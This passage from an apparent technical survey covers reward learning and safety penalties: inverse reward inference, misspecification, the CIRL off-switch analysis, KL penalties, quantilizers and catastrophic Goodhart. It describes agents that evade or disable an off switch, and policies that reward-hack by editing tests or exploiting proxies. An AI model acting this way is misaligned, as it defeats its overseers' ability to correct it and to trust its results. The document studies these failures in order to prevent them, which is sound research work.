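| Batteries | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase far from the person's path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

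The failure in the last row follows from the likelihood. If the person had no reason to go near the vase, it would be intact whether or not she cared about it, so its survival is no evidence of whether she did. Oddly, the robot did better when it was unsure where the person had started, because it also considered starting points from which her shortest path led through the vase, and it then inferred that she had avoided it. The opposite penalties don't depend on such evidence, so they protect the far-away vase, but they are blunter and also forbid the battery change that the person wants.

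The robot also has to assume how long the person has been acting. If it overestimates the time, it still learns what to avoid, because a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence that the person wants it intact. But if it assumes the person gathered only two apples in 100 steps, it concludes that they cannot have wanted apples much. The method also gives the robot no reason to preserve things that people value but did nothing to bring about, such as the oxygen in the atmosphere, which Shah and colleagues mention.

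The gridworld method required hand-coded features and full knowledge of how the environment works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned networks. Its algorithm reproduced a particular skill in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, from a single state of an optimal policy performing that skill.

### A prior on which moments matter

Asking people is more direct than watching them, but answering takes time. In preference-based learning, a person compares two stretches of behaviour, and the learner fits a reward function whose totals agree with the person's choices. A comparison doesn't show which moments decided it. If someone prefers the courier's route to the robot's, the fitted function might assign the reward to the parcel, the detour or the weather, and with few comparisons the choice among these is arbitrary.

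Verma and Metcalf (2022), in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed PRIOR ("PRIor Over Rewards") to guide reward learning from preferences. They trained one network to predict the last state of a trajectory from the earlier ones and recorded how much weight it gave to each. They trained another to predict which of two trajectories the teacher would prefer and measured how much each state contributed to the prediction. Two extra terms in the training objective then pushed the rewards towards these weights and contributions. PRIOR is therefore a penalty that favours some of the reward functions that fit the preferences over others, rather than a probability distribution over reward functions like Ramachandran and Amir's prior.

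PRIOR reportedly needs half as much feedback. In the experiment behind this claim, an agent crossed an 8-by-8 grid from one corner to the other, and PRIOR recovered a suitable reward function from 40 comparisons, while PEBBLE, an established method, needed more than 96. The comparisons came from a program that never made mistakes. Much of the difference arose because the true reward was negative everywhere, to make the agent hurry. When Verma and Metcalf forced all the learned rewards to be negative, both methods found the best policy, though PRIOR's reward function was still closer to the true one. Neither method worked when the compared segments were only three or five steps long.

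*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) introduced a simpler successor that used only the prediction of future states. On harder tasks with a simulated robot arm, it reached success rates of at least 80% with as little as half the feedback that other methods needed, and on average it recovered 20% more reward. The justification is that people judging a behaviour attend to a few telling moments, which Verma and Metcalf assume are the ones from which the rest could be predicted. However, the target rewards in these experiments were hand-coded, and a rule that adds up rewards gives every moment equal weight. The results show that the extra terms help a learner, but they are weak evidence that people judge in the way the prior assumes.

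### Separating what people want from how they err

All of these methods assume something about how people's wants lead to their behaviour. It would be better to learn this relationship too, since people are forgetful, impatient and biased in ways that no simple formula captures. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner cannot infer this relationship from behaviour alone, even with unlimited data and a preference for simple explanations.

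We can model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R). For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because one can define a planner that outputs π regardless of the reward. A courier who always goes around the seedlings might care about them and plan well, or he might want to trample them and always do the opposite of what he wants.

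Watching him in more courtyards doesn't help, because both explanations can fit whatever he does there. The natural response is to prefer the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. They then construct three *degenerate* decompositions:

| Planner | Reward function |
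|---|---|
| Outputs π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π takes, 0 for others |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π takes, 0 for others |

In the first case, the person wants nothing; in the second, he wants exactly what he does at every moment; and in the third, he hates everything he does.

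Each of these takes only a few extra lines of program once one has π. Every decomposition that fits contains π, because applying its planner to its reward function produces π, so none can be much simpler than the degenerate ones. Negating both parts of the correct pair also gives a decomposition that fits. If p is the person's real planner and R their real reward function, the planner that reverses the sign of its input and then applies p produces the same behaviour from −R. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program, so simplicity barely distinguishes what a person wants from its exact opposite.

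If R and −R are equally probable, the average reward is zero, and an agent that follows Ramachandran and Amir's theorem has no reason to prefer any action. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a worst-case theorem by Everitt and colleagues that for any policy, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half of the greatest loss that any policy could suffer under any reward function.

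One weakness of the argument is that "almost nothing" means up to a constant that depends on the programming language, and constants matter to a prior. Under the usual simplicity prior, which halves the probability for each extra bit, a difference of ten bits shifts the odds by a factor of about 1,000. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in some contrived languages the right decomposition would be the shortest. They also claim, but don't prove, that the decomposition people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because a full account of a person's biases would have to record, for instance, why an irrelevant number sways what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine. The negation result doesn't depend on this claim, and it is enough to show that simplicity is a poor guide.

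People still judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions that they did not learn from observation, and that a machine would need some of these too. The Boltzmann model with a positive α includes one such assumption, that better actions are always more likely than worse ones, which rules out the perverse courier from the start.

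### When the model of the person is wrong

Inference requires an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour, and a wrong assumption can lead to the wrong reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how wrong a behavioural model can be before the learner draws a faulty conclusion. In their set-up, the true reward R* produces behaviour g(R*), while the learner believes that a reward R produces behaviour f(R). With unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). The model f is robust to this error if R′ is always equivalent to R*. Equivalence can mean that both rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

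The model that people act optimally does worst. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it tolerates essentially no misspecification by either standard. The courtyard example shows why this model is fragile. If we assume couriers never err, a single courier who absent-mindedly cuts across the bed rules out the hypothesis that the seedlings matter, and no later observation can make it possible again.

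The Boltzmann model is more robust to wrong assumptions about the person. If the learned reward only needs to give the right optimal policies, her errors can follow quite a different pattern from the one the model assumes, as long as the action she takes most often in each state is the best one. Even by the stricter standard, the value of α can be wrong. Doubling α and halving every reward leaves each product αQ* unchanged, so the predicted behaviour is the same. A learner that assumes twice the right α therefore infers rewards half the right size, which still rank all policies correctly. In the two-hypothesis example, α did change the answer, because the robot considered only damages of 0 and 4 and could not rescale the other rewards. The size of the learned reward also matters when the robot adds it to a written one, as Shah and colleagues' robot did.

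Systematic errors are worse than random ones because more evidence can strengthen the wrong conclusion. Suppose that entering the bed does damage worth 2 and a courier discounts the future with γ = 0.5. Going straight is worth 5 − 2 = 3 to her and going round is worth 1.25, so she goes straight. A robot that assumes γ = 0.9 infers that the damage must be below 1.71. Each further crossing makes the robot more confident in that estimate, but the damage is really 2, and a designer who discounts at 0.9 would want the robot to go round. The robot also can't tell from the crossings whether the courier's impatience is a mistake or part of what she wants, which is a simple case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

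Skalse and Abate consider it unrealistic to expect an error-free model of human behaviour, except perhaps in narrow domains, so the practical question is how much error is too much. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no standard with a threshold for error in the learned reward, and gives exact conditions on how far behaviour may depart from the assumed model before the error exceeds that threshold.

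### A wrong prior and the off switch

One attraction of uncertainty about the reward is that it should make an agent accept correction. If a person who knows the intended reward tells the agent to stop, that is evidence that stopping is better. Hadfield-Menell and other colleagues proved in 2017 that under certain assumptions such an agent has an incentive to let the person switch it off. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed how much depends on the assumptions. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a game in which a person and an agent pursue the same reward but only the person knows what it is.)

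In Carey's example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where the unknown θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. A person who knows θ advises the agent. In 10% of cases, however, a programmer has made a sign error, and the agent believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. Since that is 2 or 54, both more than 1, the agent takes the risky action whatever the person advises. In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, it loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The other outcomes are worth at most 2 each, so together they contribute less than 2, and the game has a negative expected value whatever the person does.

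Adding an off switch changes nothing if the agent decides whether to obey it, because the faulty agent sees no reason to. Hard-coding the agent to shut down on command helps, because the person can then ask for the safe action and switch off any agent that disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But the faulty agent will take a route on which the switch doesn't work if one is available. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound agent shut itself down. Setting that reward equal to what the agent would have received by continuing removes this motive, but the agent will still avoid the switch for a trivial gain.

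Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failure as the sign error. Suppose the damage to the seedlings is 4, but the robot's prior allows only 0 or 1. The robot then values the straight route at 9 or 8, both more than the 7.29 it would get by going round. On either hypothesis, the gardener is making a mistake when she tells it to go round, so the robot attributes the instruction to human error. A hundred such instructions may convince it that the damage is 1 rather than 0, but they cannot make it go round, and the robot will believe it has nothing left to learn.

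Even with a correct prior, the guarantee has conditions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent shuts down when it should if four conditions hold, including that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the person has observed. Carey concludes that an off switch should depend on one small module that engineers can verify. The switch is meant to work when everything else has failed, including the prior. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a similar position from a different theorem. It proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet a standard list of requirements for accepting correction in every environment that offers an off switch, a way to tamper with the reward and a catastrophic action. It proposes keeping separate reward functions in strict order of priority, so that the safety functions rule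 out actions before the task reward is considered.

### When a range of rewards is enough

An agent need not identify the intended reward exactly to act well. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, adding a potential-based bonus, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. Uncertainty among such functions is harmless in that environment, but they may not be equivalent in another. For example, two functions that differ only in the reward for entering lava are equivalent where there is no lava, but an agent that could encounter lava needs to know which one is intended.

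Worst-case planning can also handle reward functions that disagree. A robot that goes round the seedlings earns 7.29 whether or not they matter, so it doesn't have to find out whether they do. This answers the unidentifiability argument, but only under certain conditions.

The set of plausible rewards must contain the intended one, or one that agrees with it about the choice at hand. The robot that considers only damages of 0 and 1 drives through the bed even if it is cautious, because its worst case for the straight route is 8. The planning calculation must also include the relevant hypothesis. If the robot plans with 20 samples from its posterior, a hypothesis with probability 0.2 is missing from the sample about 1% of the time, and one with probability 0.01 about 82% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that taking the worst case separately at each step was much more robust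 than taking it once for the whole trajectory. They suspected this was because no single sample then had to give a low reward to every kind of terrain at once.

Caution also works only if some available action is tolerable under every plausible reward. If both R and −R remain plausible, delivering the parcel is worth 7.29 or −7.29 and standing still is worth 0, so a cautious robot stands still. Stopping is safe but useless in a courtyard, and unsafe for a car on a motorway. In milder cases, caution only wastes opportunities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot that avoids lava because it has never seen any will also avoid a giant pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer about unfamiliar things would work better than avoiding them all.

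Finally, the rewards need a common zero. Suppose that action X is better than action Y by 10 under one hypothesis and worse by 1 under another. If Y counts as zero under both, the worst case for X is −1 and the robot picks Y. If X counts as zero, the worst case for Y is −10 and the robot picks X, even though the preferences are the same. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparing with some baseline features as one way to plan cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points: the robot's initial state, the other trajectories open to it, and its average behaviour in the training environment. The last made the robot try, by default, to encounter the same mix of terrain as in training. It worked best, they thought, because the test maps resembled the training maps, so familiar behaviour was usually still possible.

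## Penalising departure from a trusted policy

A designer who cannot infer the intended reward can train on a flawed proxy and limit how far the policy moves from one she already finds acceptable. The usual method is a KL penalty.

### The penalised objective

Let x be a complete response from a language model, r(x) its proxy reward and π(x) its probability under the policy in training. The trainer looks for the policy that maximises

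J(π) = E[r(x)] − β D(π‖π_base),

where the average is over responses drawn from π. The number β is the price, in units of reward, of moving one nat away from the base policy. With the KL divergence written out, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(x) [r(x) − β ln(π(x)/π_base(x))].

To find its maximum, define a new policy

π*(x) = π_base(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_base(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this definition for the reward gives r(x) = β ln(π*(x)/π_base(x)) + β ln Z. Substituting that into the objective cancels π_base and leaves

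J(π) = β ln Z − β D(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of states.

Suppose a model that writes code can either solve the task honestly or edit the tests. The base policy edits the tests once in a thousand attempts, and doing so earns a proxy reward 1 higher than honest work. The solution multiplies the odds of the hack by exp(1/β):

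| β | Factor on the odds | Final probability of the hack | KL divergence from the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 0.008 nats |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 0.51 nats |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 6.4 nats |

The probability rises so steeply because β is inside an exponential. A policy that always hacks is ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, from the base policy. At β = 0.1 the penalty for that distance is 0.69, which is less than the extra reward of 1. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so if the hack earned 2 more than honest work, β = 0.2 would also give 96%. If the hack is rarer, and the base policy edits the tests once in a million attempts, the final probability at β = 0.1 falls to about 2%.

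### The base policy as a prior

The solution has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the likelihood. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that this is the right way to understand the penalty. In its example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the likelihood equals that probability, and the best policy is the base policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

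A smaller β amounts to counting the same evidence several times. At β = 0.5, the likelihood in this example is the square of the probability, as though two independent judges had both passed the text. At β = 0.1 it is the tenth power, although there is still only one judge. If that judge is wrong about some kind of text, its error is counted ten times. A response with zero probability under the base policy can never gain any, as with the robot that started from p = 0.

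The penalty also preserves variety in the policy's responses. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, so a model asked for a poem would always write the same one. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse* and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite losses of fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation and dialogue.

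Korbak and colleagues separate choosing the target distribution from approximating it. Reinforcement learning is one way to approximate a target, and another is to sample from the base policy and discard unacceptable responses. A policy can therefore go wrong because the target is wrong or because training misses it. The 96% in the table comes from a wrong target, so better training would not fix it. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

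### Over-optimisation in language models

When developers train an assistant from human feedback, the base policy is usually a pretrained model fine-tuned on human demonstrations. For each response, the trainer deducts β ln(π(x)/π_base(x)) from the reward model's score. A response that is 20 times as probable as under the base policy thus loses about 3β. The average of these deductions is β times the KL divergence. Some later recipes omit the penalty.

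How far a policy can go before the reward model misleads it is hard to measure with people, because each measurement needs many new judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, from which the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and recorded the gold score along the way. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b as constants fitted to the data, the gold score followed

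R(d) = d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning, and

R(d) = d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling,

in which the model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. (The constants differ between the two formulas.) Both curves rise and then fall. If a = 1 and b = 0.5 in the first, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7, or 7.4 nats, and is back to zero at about 55 nats. The proxy score goes on rising past the peak, so a developer who watches only the proxy can't see the decline.

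Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats from the base policy, and its predictions then held up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no benefit. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation, yet its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from the base policy.

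Gao and colleagues found that varying the strength of the KL penalty did not improve the curve. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty made the policy stop sooner, much as ending the training early would have. At a given distance, penalised policies had a higher proxy score but no higher gold score. The researchers warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings, and they tested the penalty with only one size of policy and one size of reward model. If the result holds more widely, the penalty is useful for choosing where on the curve to stop, but the developer still has to find the peak.

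They also asked why the gold score falls at all. Suppose the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting responses with a proxy score 2 points higher then raises the expected gold score by 1 point, because noise accounts for the other point on average. The proxy overstates the improvement, but the gold score still rises. The observed fall must have another cause, possibly errors with heavier tails than a normal distribution.

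Similar curves appear in methods that train directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data do not favour the logarithmic form over that alternative. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the amount of preference data.

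### Quantilizers

The KL penalty limits only the average departure from the base policy, so a policy can still make one dangerous action far more probable. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, which limits how much more probable each action can become. It ranks actions by the proxy, keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to a fraction q, and picks among these in proportion to their base probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work.

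Dividing by q makes the probabilities of the kept actions add up to one, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was:

π_q(x) ≤ π_base(x)/q.

Now let c(x) be any harm that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ π_q(x) c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ π_base(x) c(x).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base policy. This bound is useful because it holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is, and the harms that matter are the ones she left out of the proxy.

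In the coding example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 edits the tests at most 1% of the time. This limit holds whether the hack earns 1 point more than honest work or 1,000, because only the ranking matters. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base policy is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Another policy with the same divergence could edit the tests 43% of the time. According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on harm.

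The bound depends on how safe the base policy is, and in practice that policy may be an imperfect imitation of trusted behaviour. If careful people would cause a disaster once in a thousand attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause one as often as once in ten. The bound also weakens over repeated decisions. With q = 0.1 at each of three steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 1,000 times as probable as under the base policy. MIRI acknowledges that standard quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to Markov decision processes and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the policy.

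### Proxies that correlate with the intended reward

Neither approach so far uses information about how good the proxy is. *Correlated Proxies* observes that a designer usually picks a proxy because it tracks what she wants in the behaviour she has in mind. It calls a reward function a *correlated proxy* if its correlation ρ with the intended reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits, weighted by occupancy.

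The definition places no condition on states that the base policy never visits. Optimisation tends to lead to these states, because a policy can get a high proxy reward there without a high intended reward. In the motorway example, human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on the slip road, so the correlation between speed and journey time in normal traffic does not show how the two are related under a policy that makes cars stop there.

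How much harm this can do depends on the correlation and on the distance between the occupancy measures. Measure each reward in standard deviations from its average under the base policy. The proxy then splits into two parts:

proxy = ρ × intended reward + √(1 − ρ²) × n,

where n is an error with mean 0 and variance 1 that is uncorrelated with the intended reward under the base policy. A new policy visits different states, so the average of n may no longer be zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that average to √χ², where

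χ² = Σ μ(s, a) [μ(s, a)/μ_base(s, a) − 1]

is the *chi-squared divergence* between the new policy's occupancy measure μ and that of the base policy. Rearranging gives the theorem in *Correlated Proxies*:

intended gain ≥ (1/ρ) [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)].

With ρ = 0.8, the square root of 1 − ρ² is 0.6. A policy that raises the proxy by 0.5 standard deviations at χ² = 0.25 must raise the intended reward by at least (0.5 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.25. For a policy that raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations at χ² = 16, the lower bound is (2 − 2.4)/0.8 = −0.5, so it may be worse than the base policy.

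The theorem suggests maximising the proxy minus a multiple of √χ², with a smaller multiple for a better proxy. It guarantees an improvement only if the right-hand side is positive. To calculate the right-hand side, the designer needs an estimate of ρ, which would require judging a sample of the base policy's behaviour by what she really wants.

Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy does things that the base policy almost never does. If a policy always does something the base policy does once in a thousand times, its KL divergence from the base policy is 6.9 nats and √χ² is about 32. If the base policy does it once in a million times, the KL divergence only doubles, to 13.8 nats, while √χ² rises to 1,000.

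Comparing occupancies also catches small changes in action whose effects add up. In the simulator for diabetes patients, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that tended to give slightly less insulin than the base policy stayed close to it in action probabilities, but glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* also proves that almost no penalty on action probabilities can support a general lower bound like the one above. The two measures coincide for a chatbot whose whole response counts as one action, but they differ for an agent that uses tools over many steps.

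Occupancies are harder to compute than action probabilities. The researchers trained a second network to tell the learned policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and used its output to estimate the ratio between the two occupancies. They tried a range of penalty strengths with five random seeds each. The table gives the median intended reward at the best strength for each penalty, where higher is better:

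| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomato gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
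| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Intended reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

In the tomato gridworld, a robot should water plants, but it also receives proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear watered.

Penalties on occupancy did best in all four environments where the two measures differ. They recovered most of what training on the intended reward achieved in glucose monitoring, but only a small part in the pandemic simulator. The advantage of chi-squared over KL is less certain. For the language model it was 0.13 points, while results with the KL penalty had a standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds, and the "intended" reward there was only a larger reward model. The researchers also chose the best penalty strength using the intended reward, which a designer can't do. They found that occupancy penalties and chi-squared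 penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, which would make it less risky to choose a strength without the intended reward.

### When no penalty weight works

A penalty on distance applies to good and bad departures alike. The gridworld test in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, published in June 2026, measured how often this leaves no usable penalty weight. The *frozen* policy had learned in a safe version of the world, where it could not hack, and then stopped learning. The *hacking* policy had trained on the proxy reward and the *good* policy on the intended reward. The researchers scored each policy by its proxy return minus the penalty weight λ times the distance between its occupancy measure and the frozen policy's. They then checked whether any λ gave the good policy the highest score.

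Suppose the frozen policy earns a proxy return of 5, the good one 8 and the hacking one 20, and that the good policy is at distance 2 and the hacking one at distance 3. For the good policy to beat the frozen one, 8 − 2λ must exceed 5, so λ must be below 1.5. For it to beat the hacking one, 8 − 2λ must exceed 20 − 3λ, so λ must be above 12. No λ does both. The table shows the share of ten random seeds in which a suitable λ existed:

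| Action rule | Distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Softmax makes an action more probable the higher its estimated value. The ε-greedy rule takes the action with the highest estimated value but takes a random action 5% of the time. In Rocks and Diamonds, the robot should collect diamonds, but a switch raises the proxy reward for a rock from −1 to 10. No penalty weight worked in any seed in this environment.

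The test ranks three finished policies and does not train with the penalty, so training might still have found a policy between the frozen one and the good one. This is also why the result doesn't contradict the success in the tomato gridworld of *Correlated Proxies*. The base policy there was different, and the penalised policy only had to improve on it.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning* screens the learner's experience rather than its behaviour. The learner first builds a reward model and estimates of long-term value from data without hacks. Later, when a step's reward differs from the reward model's prediction, the method makes two copies of the learner and trains both for a while, one with the step in its data and one without it. It scores both resulting policies by the current reward model and value estimates, and discards the step if including it lowers the score. The early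 data thus act as a prior on the reward. If the scores are always within ε of the intended return, accepting a step lowers that return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out.

In the four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed nearly as well as the policy trained on the intended reward, while ordinary learners hacked the reward. Much of the protection came from the clean early data, and without any such data the method did no better than an ordinary learner. With the data, freezing the early reward model and dropping the screening worked as well in five of the seven tasks, but failed badly where that model contained errors. Tomato Watering also required a model of the world that did not treat plants as watered when they only appeared to be. The method would not have stopped the CoastRunners boat from circling if the early reward model had learned to reward hitting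 the targets, because circling would then have scored well.

### Penalising only doubtful samples

A third option is to keep the penalty but apply it only where the proxy looks unreliable. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this for text-to-image models. It ranks each batch of images by the proxy and by two other reward models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 10% and 20% on the other two is suspicious. The method applies the KL penalty only to roughly the most suspicious 10% of images. It also gives extra credit to good images that differ from others for the same prompt.

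One experiment trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to follow prompts about the number, position and attributes of objects. To check for hacking, the researchers used HPSv3, a model of human preferences that played no part in the training:

| Training | Proxy score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
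| KL penalty on all images | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the proxy score of unpenalised training and avoided most of the damage, but its images still scored slightly lower on HPSv3 than before training and clearly lower than with the ordinary penalty. Two of the paper's other quality measures are weaker evidence, because GARDO also uses the models behind them to choose which images to penalise.

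He and colleagues also replace the base policy with the current policy whenever the two have drifted too far apart, or after a set number of steps. This lets the model learn things that the original could hardly do. For example, after training on drawing one to nine objects, its success at drawing exactly ten rose from 1% to 38%. But after each reset, the penalty no longer counts the earlier drift. In the coding example, training to the optimum at β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of the hack by 7.4. Five such rounds, with a reset after each, multiply the odds by 7.4⁵, or about 22,000, the same as training once to the optimum at β = 0.1.

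## Two ways the penalty on departure fails

Developers keep a policy close to its base policy, hoping that a small departure can do only a little harm. According to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2026 still use a KL penalty for this. Two papers from 2024 show how a policy can stay within a small KL divergence and still go badly wrong. In one, the proxy reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. In the other, the base policy only imitates a trusted policy and gives some probability to actions the trusted policy would never take.

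### Light and heavy tails

Suppose the proxy reward is the intended reward plus an error. Even if most errors are small, it matters how often a huge one occurs. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−sx) with s above 0. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. Financial returns are a familiar heavy-tailed example.

The standard normal distribution is light-tailed, as is an exponential distribution in which a value exceeds x with probability e^(−x). A power law in which a value exceeds x with probability 1/x³ is heavy-tailed. A value above 10 occurs once in 1,000 draws under the power law, once in 22,000 under the exponential and about once in 10²³ under the normal. Values above 20 are rarer than values above 10 by a factor of 8 under the power law, 22,000 under the exponential and more than 10⁶⁵ under the normal.

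### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL limit does not protect against heavy-tailed errors. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy and has a finite mean, then however high the target and however small the KL limit, some policy within the limit has a mean proxy reward above the target.

To construct such a policy, pick a high threshold t and a number c. The new policy gives responses that score above t a total probability of c/t, and scales down the probability of all other responses to make room. The rare high-scoring responses then contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the average proxy reward. If p is the probability that the base policy exceeds t, the KL divergence is

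(c/t) ln[(c/t)/p] + (1 − c/t) ln[(1 − c/t)/(1 − p)].

As t grows, the second term vanishes and the first is at most (c/t) ln(1/p). With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the whole cost shrinks to zero. For c = 10, the costs in nats are:

| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding it | Power law | Exponential | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
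| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 | 50,000 |

The result carries over to language models, because a model can reproduce any distribution over finished texts by choosing its token probabilities accordingly.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the intended reward is light-tailed under the base policy, a small KL divergence can change its average only slightly. For a normally distributed intended reward, a divergence of d nats can raise the average by at most √(2d) standard deviations, which is 0.2 for the 0.02 nats in the last row. As the divergence shrinks towards zero, the proxy reward can grow without limit while the policy becomes no more useful than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

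Kwa and colleagues note that applying the KL penalty to occupancy measures does not help, because the weakness lies in KL divergence itself. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the factor by which each response's probability changes, weighted by how often the policy uses that response. In the power-law column, the high-scoring responses become 100,000, 10 million and 1 billion times as probable as before, while the KL divergence falls and the chi-squared divergence rises from about 10,000 to 1 million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would rule out all three policies, because under it no response can become more than ten times as probable.

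The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty the reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together. They worry more about training methods that adjust the penalty to hold the KL divergence near a fixed target. A policy trained this way can make its rare hacks more extreme only if it reduces the divergence elsewhere, either by hacking less often or by giving up improvements in its ordinary responses. Once the hacks supply most of the proxy reward, giving up those improvements loses less of that reward than hacking less often.

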